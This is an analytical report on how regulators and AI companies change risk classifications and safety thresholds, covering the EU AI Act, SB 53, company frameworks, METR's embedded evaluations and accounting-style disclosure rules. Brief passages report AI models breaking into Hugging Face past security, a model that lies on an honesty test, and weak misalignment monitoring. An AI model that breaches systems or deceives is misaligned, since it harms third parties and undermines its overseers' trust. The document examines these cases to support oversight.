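The courts offer little help here. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and court review. BIS used this exemption in January 2026 to put the H200 rule into effect without consulting the public. BIS barely explained why it dropped the presumption of denial, but the exemption meant that nobody could ask a judge to strike the rule down as arbitrary. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute.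 But when the government loosens a control, the affected companies are usually pleased, and the people who might one day suffer from a stronger Chinese military would struggle to show a court that the rule had injured them. When the government tightens a control, companies have reason not to sue because they still need its goodwill for their next licence.

Congress has more power to find out, because the same statute requires Commerce to hand over licensing information when the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committee asks for it. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, used this power to demand records on the planned chip sales (Office of Rep. Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*). In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance Mast's bill on chip licences, despite White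 House opposition (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). In June Rep. Liccardo's office wrote to Lutnick with questions about the order on Anthropic and what it meant for other AI developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The largest disclosure came on 19 November, when Mast's committee published the licence figures for December to May. Mast called it the most detailed in the statute's history. Without it, nobody outside the government could have calculated that 31 per cent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list. The figures show who received approval and for how many chips, but not what the reviewing agencies thought of each buyer or whether any agency objected. They also do not cover the H20, so the public still cannot tell whether anyone in the government lowered the estimate of the supercomputer risk between April and July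 2025.

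## When may a regulator change the risk class of an AI system?

US officials reversed decisions on chips and models through private letters, with little explanation. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets out in advance who may change a risk class and what they have to show. One class covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that pose "systemic risk". Another covers "high-risk" systems, which use AI for sensitive purposes such as ranking job applicants. In July 2026 EU lawmakers amended the rules on high-risk systems before most of them had begun to apply.

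### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

A general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities". These are hard to measure, so *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, published online by the European Commission (the EU's executive), presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

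The provider may contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must show that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. The argument must be about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). For example, a provider might show that an expensive training run went badly and produced a model no better than much smaller ones. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the class.

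The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, training data, computing power and kinds of input and output. Officials weigh the criteria together (European Commission's *Recital 111*), so outsiders can't recalculate the result, much as they can't recalculate OpenAI's "holistic judgment".

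### A new-evidence test in law

Once the Commission has designated a model, its provider can ask for a reassessment under Article 52(5). The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The provider must wait six months after the designation before asking, and another six months after each reassessment that keeps the model in the class.

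Suppose the Commission designates Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, on 1 March. Its developer can't ask for a reassessment before 1 September. Reassuring results from a laboratory trial in June would count as a new reason, but the fact that such tests are generally imprecise would not. Lost sales since March would be new, but they aren't evidence of whether Heron is dangerous.

This is the new-evidence test with a waiting period. Like the informal version, it makes the regulator's own mistakes hard to correct. If the Commission misread Heron's results in March, the developer would have no new reason to offer and would probably have to go to court. Even when a request meets every condition, the Commission "may" reassess the model but is not required to.

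As worded, Article 52(5) covers only models that the Commission has designated. If a model is in the class because its training used more than 10^25 operations, the provider can object only in the notification. That number can't fall afterwards, so the presumption lasts unless the threshold changes.

The Act sets different conditions for other changes.

| Change | Who decides | What they have to show |
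|---|---|---|
| A model over the threshold stays out of the class | Commission, on the provider's argument | The model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk |
| A designated model leaves the class | Commission, on the provider's request | Objective, detailed and new reasons, after six months |
| The computing threshold moves | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The change is necessary to reflect the state of the art |
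| A use leaves the high-risk list | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The use no longer poses significant risks, and overall protection does not fall |
| A system in a listed area counts as not high-risk | The provider | A written assessment |
| Lawmakers rewrite any of these rules | Parliament and the Council | Nothing comparable |

A company that wants one model reclassified therefore faces the strictest demand for new evidence. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, can reclassify thousands of systems without meeting that demand. There is a democratic case for this, because elected lawmakers may decide to accept more risk even if they have learned nothing new about it. They are also unlike an American agency, which may have to defend a change of policy in court. But an outsider can't assume that a change in the law rests on the kind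 of new evidence a company would have to provide.

### Which way should the computing threshold move?

The Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. But the same evidence could justify raising or lowering the threshold.

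Suppose that better algorithms triple what developers get from each operation every year, and that the largest training runs grow fourfold every year. After two years, a developer would need only a ninth as many operations to build a model of a given capability, so the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^24 operations to keep covering the same capabilities. But its guidelines, in a copy hosted by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to "the most advanced" models. To keep covering only those models, the Commission would have to raise the threshold sixteenfold, to 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which is 144 times the lower figure.

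If the Commission raised the threshold, an older model could leave the class without becoming any safer, just because newer models had overtaken it. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools of 2021 when it classifies them. If the Commission left the threshold unchanged, the models just below it would become more capable over time. In this example, after two years such a model would be as capable as one that had originally needed nine times as many operations. The threshold was still 10^25 operations in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

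### When the provider classifies its own system

The Act lists areas, including recruitment, education and biometric identification, in which an AI system normally counts as high-risk. A provider may decide that its system is an exception if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work. But a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

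A provider of recruitment software that only removes duplicate applications could call this a narrow procedural task and so keep the software out of the high-risk class. The provider must write down its assessment before selling the software, show it to national authorities if they ask, and register the software in an EU database, but nobody has to approve the decision first. Because the company that decides also saves money by staying out of the high-risk class, outsiders need the register to spot doubtful cases.

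In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration. Lawmakers kept it, but they no longer require providers to list the countries where the system is on sale or to submit "a short summary of the grounds" for treating it as not high-risk (original wording, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*). The European Commission's current *Annex VIII* still requires providers to register what the system is for and which of the four conditions they rely on, but not why they think the condition applies.

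Lawmakers said they wanted to cut costs and make registration more proportionate. But the provider still has to write the full assessment, so adding a short summary would cost very little. Sixty organisations, public authorities and individuals had said that even the Commission's broader rollback offered "negligible benefits for companies", according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus*. A summary might have revealed trade secrets or become boilerplate, but lawmakers gave neither reason.

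### The Digital Omnibus

The change to registration was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The table compares the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) with the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 | Reason in the final law |
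|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in the listed high-risk areas, due 2 August 2026 | Start date depends on when standards or other support are ready | Start on 2 December 2027 | Standards and national authorities are late, which raises costs |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, due 2 August 2027 | As above | Start on 2 August 2028 | As above |
| Registration of systems that providers exempt | Abolished | Kept, with two items removed | Lower costs |
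| Which product components count as safety components | No change | Narrower definition | The old definition was unclear and might cover too much |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No change | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Such tools have spread since 2024 |

Lawmakers reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The law postponing the duties in the listed areas took effect on 27 July, six days before they were due to start. This timing is not evidence of motive, because any postponement has to come before the original deadline, whatever the reason for it.

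The stated reasons for the delay are largely true. The standards that would tell companies in technical detail how to comply were late. Member states were supposed to name a contact point for supervising the rules by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026 but published only a draft, on 19 May (Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*). The EU was therefore partly citing its own failures as grounds for postponing its own rules, much as Anthropic rewrote most of the rules it had missed. But companies didn't cause most of these failures, and enforcing duties that nobody had explained would have penalised companies for them.

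All of this evidence concerns whether companies and regulators were ready. The EU eased its high-risk rules, but neither the Commission nor the lawmakers claimed that the systems had become less dangerous. Software that ranks job applicants is still on the high-risk list, and its provider now has 16 more months to meet the Act's requirements. If the software rejects people unfairly, it can continue to do so during that time.

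The delay can also have permanent effects. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The original Act had the same exemption, but moving the date extends it to systems launched in the extra months. If a company sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027, it can keep selling that version indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. Frequent updates may end the exemption for many products, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Still, late standards don't justify exempting a product launched during the delay once the standards exist, so the delay only partly passes the fit test.

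The fixed dates also fit the evidence less closely than the Commission's original plan, under which the duties would have started earlier if the standards had been ready earlier. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but the duties will now not start until December 2027, even if the standards are ready a year earlier.

The new definition of a safety component is closer to a real reclassification. AI in a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Lawmakers have now excluded AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, software that stops the doors closing on someone's hand would still be a safety component. Software that decides which car answers a call normally would not, unless a fault in it could send a car off with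 its doors open. The distinction is sensible, but it rests on an argument about what the class was meant to cover, and lawmakers cited no study of systems that the old definition had wrongly included.

The ban on sexual images is the clearest response to new evidence of harm. It also applies to general image generators whose makers don't take reasonable steps to prevent such images, so it imposes costs on mainstream companies. Lawmakers were evidently willing to tighten the Act as well as loosen it, which counts against the view that they were only doing what industry wanted.

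### Impact evidence and outside pressure

The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment with major proposals, comparing the options and their likely effects. It didn't publish one for these amendments, saying they were "technical in nature" and left no policy options worth comparing. It published a staff paper instead, and estimated savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million for businesses, public authorities and the public. The memorandum accompanying the proposal gives no figure for the harm that postponing the duties might cause, so a reader can't weigh the savings against it.

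There were options to compare, such as a shorter delay or a delay without the permanent exemption. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* objected that the package contained substantive changes whose effects nobody had properly assessed. The Commission had argued that fundamental rights were safe because its amendments didn't affect which systems the Act regulated. Lawmakers then narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved AI in machinery to a separate law, so that argument doesn't apply to the final text. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

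Amnesty International's *Open Letter* accused the Commission of breaking its own rules on preparing legislation. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, upheld a similar complaint about three other proposals, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farming. The Commission had skipped the impact assessment for all three because it considered them urgent. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) found maladministration. The rules didn't define urgency, the Commission kept poor records of who had asked for the exemptions and why, and in one case its departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment.

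The ruling doesn't cover the AI proposal, for which the Commission gave a different excuse. But in April 2026 the Commission said it would distinguish major initiatives from "targeted" ones, which make existing laws work better without significantly altering their aims. It could easily have described the AI proposal as targeted. The Ombudsman said it was too early to judge what the new category would mean in practice.

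Critics explain the Digital Omnibus differently, as a response to pressure from industry and the US government. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, says that the deal "emboldens industry lobbying". But that is a claim about what companies will do next, so it doesn't show what moved the Commission. The evidence that companies wanted a delay is stronger. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in an open letter. Within days a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one.

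The standards and the national authorities were late by then, so the reversal fits either explanation. The Commission's memorandum mentions "a large number of bilateral meetings" with interested parties in 2025 but doesn't name them, so it doesn't show who asked for which change. The evidence of American influence is weaker still. US officials had openly attacked the EU's technology rules, but no public document connects their complaints to a particular amendment.

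The largest companies would not necessarily benefit most from lighter rules. The Good Lobby, a civil society group, points out that these companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller competitors, so heavy rules may strengthen their position.

Some delay would probably have been necessary even if no company had asked for one, because few authorities and standards were in place. But that shortage doesn't show that the delay had to be exactly this long or that the permanent exemption was needed. Removing the public summary has the weakest justification, because missing standards don't explain it and it saves companies little.

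### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It soon had reason to consider using these powers, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, 高 reports. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents. By mid-October, the incidents had become the rules' first enforcement test, according to Euronews (2026, *EU’s AI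 rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).

A regulator can enforce the rules against a model without reclassifying it. The Act has only one systemic-risk class, so when OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical level, the EU had no higher class to move the model to.

By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not announced a designation of any model, a reassessment under Article 52(5) or a change to the computing threshold. It also seems not to have published the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires. Without that list, outsiders can't tell when a model leaves the class. They might never learn that a provider had persuaded the Commission to keep a model out, even if the list were published, because the Act doesn't require a list of successful objections.

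## What must be disclosed today when a threshold changes, and who checks it?

A provider can persuade the EU that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class without the public being told, but the rules on a developer's own safety framework are stricter. Since 1 January 2026, Californian law has required large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. New York will require the same from 2027. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice must explain every change to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

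### The duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its duties on frameworks apply only to "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (Mayer Brown, 2025).

Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines its thresholds, which safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk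 assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. California's Attorney General enforces the law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 on frameworks. The EU's code is voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code covers every update to a framework and requires a change log that describes how and why the framework changed. The AI Office gets the full text, but the public may get only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

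| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same developers | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Which changes | Material ones | Material ones | All updates |
| What they must produce | New framework and a justification | New framework and a justification | Change log with version number and date |
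| Who receives it | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

### What counts as material, and as a justification?

SB 53 does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025) or specify what a justification must contain. An analysis for the California State Assembly says the bill sets no standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

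Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model that scored 64 against a limit of 60, raises the limit to 70 and writes, "We have updated our biological threshold to reflect our current understanding of the risk." That is a justification in the ordinary sense, but it cites no evidence, so a reader can't check whether the evidence is new or whether it supports a limit of 70. The EU code's requirement to say "why" is just as open-ended, although the AI Office can ask the company further questions.

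Another problem is that SB 53's deadline allows a company to write its justification weeks after releasing the model. Heron's developer could change its framework on 1 March, release the model on 10 March and publish its reasons on 30 March. By contrast, when American judges review an agency's decision, they ignore reasons the agency thought of afterwards.

Whether SB 53 requires a justification also depends on where the change is made. The table shows whether it would require one for each of the five changes that would alone have let Heron ship. These answers are readings of the statute's text, which no court has interpreted.

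| Change | Justification required? |
|---|---|
| The threshold now compares Heron with models already on sale | Yes, if the change is material |
| The pass mark rises from 60 to 70 | Only if the framework contains the pass mark |
| Account monitoring replaces strong filters | Yes, if the framework specified the filters and the change is material |
| The committee strikes out 12 leaked questions | Probably not, because the framework stays the same |
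| The committee loses its power to block a release | Probably, if the framework described that power |

A developer can therefore avoid the duty by keeping its framework general and putting the details in internal documents. It may have honest reasons for this, since test questions about pathogens shouldn't be public and pass marks need frequent adjustment. The developer must publish a summary of results with each model, but the statute doesn't specifically require the summary to mention the 12 questions.

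SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A pretext could break the law, but a motivated revision usually would not, because the people making it are usually sincere and can defend it. The exemption is sensible because companies would publish less if they could be fined for honest mistakes.

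Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later read the missing passages. But they only have to keep what they removed from a published document, so Heron's developer could delete the emails in which its staff discussed the new limit.

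### Two frameworks at one company

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI also has two documents, its Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework that it wrote for Californian and European law.

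If only the compliance document counts legally, the duty to justify a material change applies to that document and not to the policy that contains the detailed thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, including the one that dropped the promise to pause. On this reading, Anthropic owed California no justification for any of them.

It published reasons in its change log anyway, and they show how much a "justification" can vary. It said it reworded the novel-weapons threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern". That reason would probably satisfy SB 53, but a reader can't apply the new-evidence test or the fit test to it. The July entry on automated research is more useful because it identifies a fault in the old wording, which readers can check.

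In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by defending both the framework and the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

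The defence has some merit. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, so lawyers would advise against putting an experimental promise in it. Binding promises can also distort the findings that trigger them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable findings as a result, but his account is unusually direct testimony from an insider that a strict threshold puts pressure on the people who decide whether a model has crossed it. A legal penalty would add to that pressure.

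A company may leave out numbers it expects to change because it needs flexibility. That need is a weaker reason to leave out binding safeguards altogether, since the company could promise a minimum it never expects to revise.

### Alleged breaches

Gallagher describes three cases in which companies appear to have broken or sidestepped their frameworks. One is OpenAI's disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment, which the company justified by saying that the model lacked long-range autonomy. According to Gallagher, OpenAI admits it has no robust way to measure such autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

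Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations and found nothing to prevent a release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed within a week with its own model card, which the Midas Project took as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model. If Google did run the further evaluations, it may have kept its promise, but outsiders could not see the results when the product came out.

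xAI's case dates from 2025, before SB 53 applied. Its final framework lacked the cyberattack thresholds of the draft but did bar the company from deploying a model that lies more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. That exemption changed the threshold's scope without changing its text. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. One score just under a limit proves little.

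Gallagher reports no penalty in any of these cases. The maximum fine under SB 53, $1 million, would hardly matter to such companies. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A public finding that a company had broken the law could cost it far more in lost customers and investors, but someone would have to bring a case first.

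### Changes proposed in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July without triggering any disclosure rule, and the public found out because OpenAI revealed it. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their protections against models that get around internal security.

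The request fits the evidence from the breach, but OpenAI defines an incident narrowly. A model would have to be capable of both bypassing a third party's security and compromising its confidential information. A model that escaped onto the internet without doing either would not count. The proposal would burden OpenAI less than some rivals, because OpenAI had already begun monitoring its training runs more closely. The proposal would not clarify when a company must justify a new threshold or what the justification must contain.

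Other proposals could remove the duty altogether. Gallagher reports that in March the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger in some ways than a rival proposal in Congress, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

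### Trackers and reviews of procedure

From January 2027, Californian officials will publish annual reports on what they learn under SB 53, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, according to ZwillGen (2025). The reports therefore won't show why a particular company moved a threshold. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the statute doesn't require them to publish these summaries.

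Outsiders therefore do most of the public checking, by comparing documents. The Midas Project's Watchtower site records changes to company policies and apparent breaches, METR surveys the frameworks, and SaferAI scores them and has noted that revisions are hard to judge without a change log. These groups can catch an unannounced change from "will" to "may". They can also ask companies awkward questions, as the Midas Project did about Deep Think, but can't make them answer. Because they see only the published text, they would miss a new pass mark in an internal protocol.

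A company can also hire someone to check whether it followed its own procedures. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised a review about once a year of procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes. For Heron, the reviewer would confirm that the safety committee met, that the right person signed the new limit and that the change log mentions it. The reviewer would have no reason to ask whether a model that scores 69 is safe to release. The review would still catch a skipped step, and that kind of lapse was some of the strongest evidence against the Pentagon in its case with Anthropic.

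Gallagher argues that auditing won't help while companies write the standards that auditors apply. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it complied, because Anthropic wrote the framework to be easy to comply with. In financial reporting, a separate body writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees it. The policy writer Dean Ball replies that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to know the best rules. Gallagher accepts that officials shouldn't write the technical standards, and cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for a market in regulation. The government would decide what results it wanted, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop technical methods for achieving them.

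### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators could instead see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

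Anthropic gave six METR employees desks and company equipment, and they can use its internal tools about as freely as its own risk assessors can, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it also decides whether a passage falls into one of them. METR may say publicly that Anthropic has required redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise.

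METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with less access. In May, METR (2026) assessed the February report's argument that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because later evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do such research. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR reviewed both versions.

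The next review covered the August report's chapter on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, saw only the company's internal version of the report. They worked under the old terms, which let Anthropic veto or redact the review, but Anthropic removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

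METR published its first results under the new terms on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had judged that they fell just short of it.

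The same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it.

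Anthropic has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to keep the evidence secret. If the evidence shows how Anthropic speeds up its research, publishing it could help rivals do the same, and this threshold concerns the danger of faster AI research. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead. An outsider can't tell the two motives apart, because both would lead the company to remove the same passages. Wider access seems to have made the problem worse. When METR saw only the report, Anthropic had a veto but removed nothing. METR's new access included much more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

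Anthropic told investors three days before METR published that it might be about to meet the threshold, and five days after METR published, it said it had. METR's work may have influenced that finding, or both may have followed from the same internal data. Either way, Anthropic would have found it harder to keep denying that it had crossed the threshold once an outside group had seen the data and called a crossing plausible.

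### Can a reviewer who depends on access be independent?

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' rules would probably force METR to withdraw because of such conflicts, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published the terms. The terms address the fear that Anthropic could suppress a bad review, but not the objection that it can revoke METR's authority.

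The auditor experiment described earlier gives some support to this worry, since auditors who merely imagined that a company had hired them were more likely to approve its accounts. METR's staff may have good reasons for wanting to keep their access, such as being there when a more dangerous model arrives, but wanting to keep it could still make them gentler.

METR's published reviews don't settle whether it is independent of Anthropic. Its reviews in May, October and November all criticised Anthropic's evidence or doubted one of its findings, which a captured reviewer would be less likely to do. All three also accepted that the overall risk was low, but an independent reviewer would have done the same if the risk really was low, so this agreement is weak evidence either way. A better test would be a case where METR thinks the risk is high and Anthropic disagrees.

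Readers could judge METR for themselves if they could see its evidence. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, makes this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra thinks most company claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so evaluators should first produce and publish much more evidence. Outside scientists would then have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgement. Publication would also expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the company. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, Anthropic's redactions prevented much of this scrutiny for the threshold on automated research.

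As an outside reviewer, METR can partly make up for redactions by telling readers whether it thinks they are justified. In March, METR (2026) read the full version of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them.

Reviewing a risk report is also different from reviewing a change to a threshold. The introduction to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy, including the new wording of the thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. METR's two reviews of that report are about the chapters on misalignment and automated research. A reviewer could judge whether a model has crossed a threshold without reading any emails about whether Anthropic was right to move that threshold in July.

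EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a law guaranteed evaluators access, a company could no longer withdraw it after a bad review.

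## What record would let an outsider audit a reassessment?

Guaranteed access would help an evaluator only if the organisation had written down why it moved a threshold. Accounting and medical research have had rules for decades on what people must disclose when they change how they measure something. The accounting rules are a model for what to ask organisations to record, while the experience of medical research shows what happens when such rules aren't enforced.

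### How accountants handle a changed method

Managers can sometimes raise a company's reported profit just by changing its accounting methods. *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* (2005), issued by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), is the standard behind the current American rules on such changes, ASC 250. Under it, a company must keep its existing method unless a new standard requires a change or the company can show that the new method is "preferable".

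The company must then recalculate earlier years as if it had always used the new method. In FASB's example, a firm changes how it values its stock of goods. It had reported net income of $540 under the old method, and a year later it reports $482 under the new one, which looks like a fall of 11 per cent. Under the new method, the earlier figure would have been $576, so income fell by 16 per cent when both years are measured the same way. The firm must publish all these figures and what it would have earned in the latest year under the old method ($470).

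FASB, which sets US accounting standards, has different rules for changes of estimate, which result from new information, changes of method, and corrections of errors. A company that learns its machines wear out sooner than expected changes its figures from then on and leaves past years alone. If it finds an arithmetic error, it must correct the past years and describe the error. These categories also suit AI risk thresholds, because new information, a past mistake and a preference for a different rule need different support. FASB admits that a change of method can be hard to tell from a change of estimate.

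Companies listed on a stock exchange must also file a letter from their auditor agreeing that the new accounting method is preferable, according to the *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) by staff at the SEC, the US financial regulator. The staff have objected to changes when the company and its auditor couldn't show that the new method was preferable, and they warn that following the rest of the industry may not be a good enough reason. A law review article, *Instruction H(f) and Preferability* (1977), describes the aim as allowing only changes that improve financial reporting.

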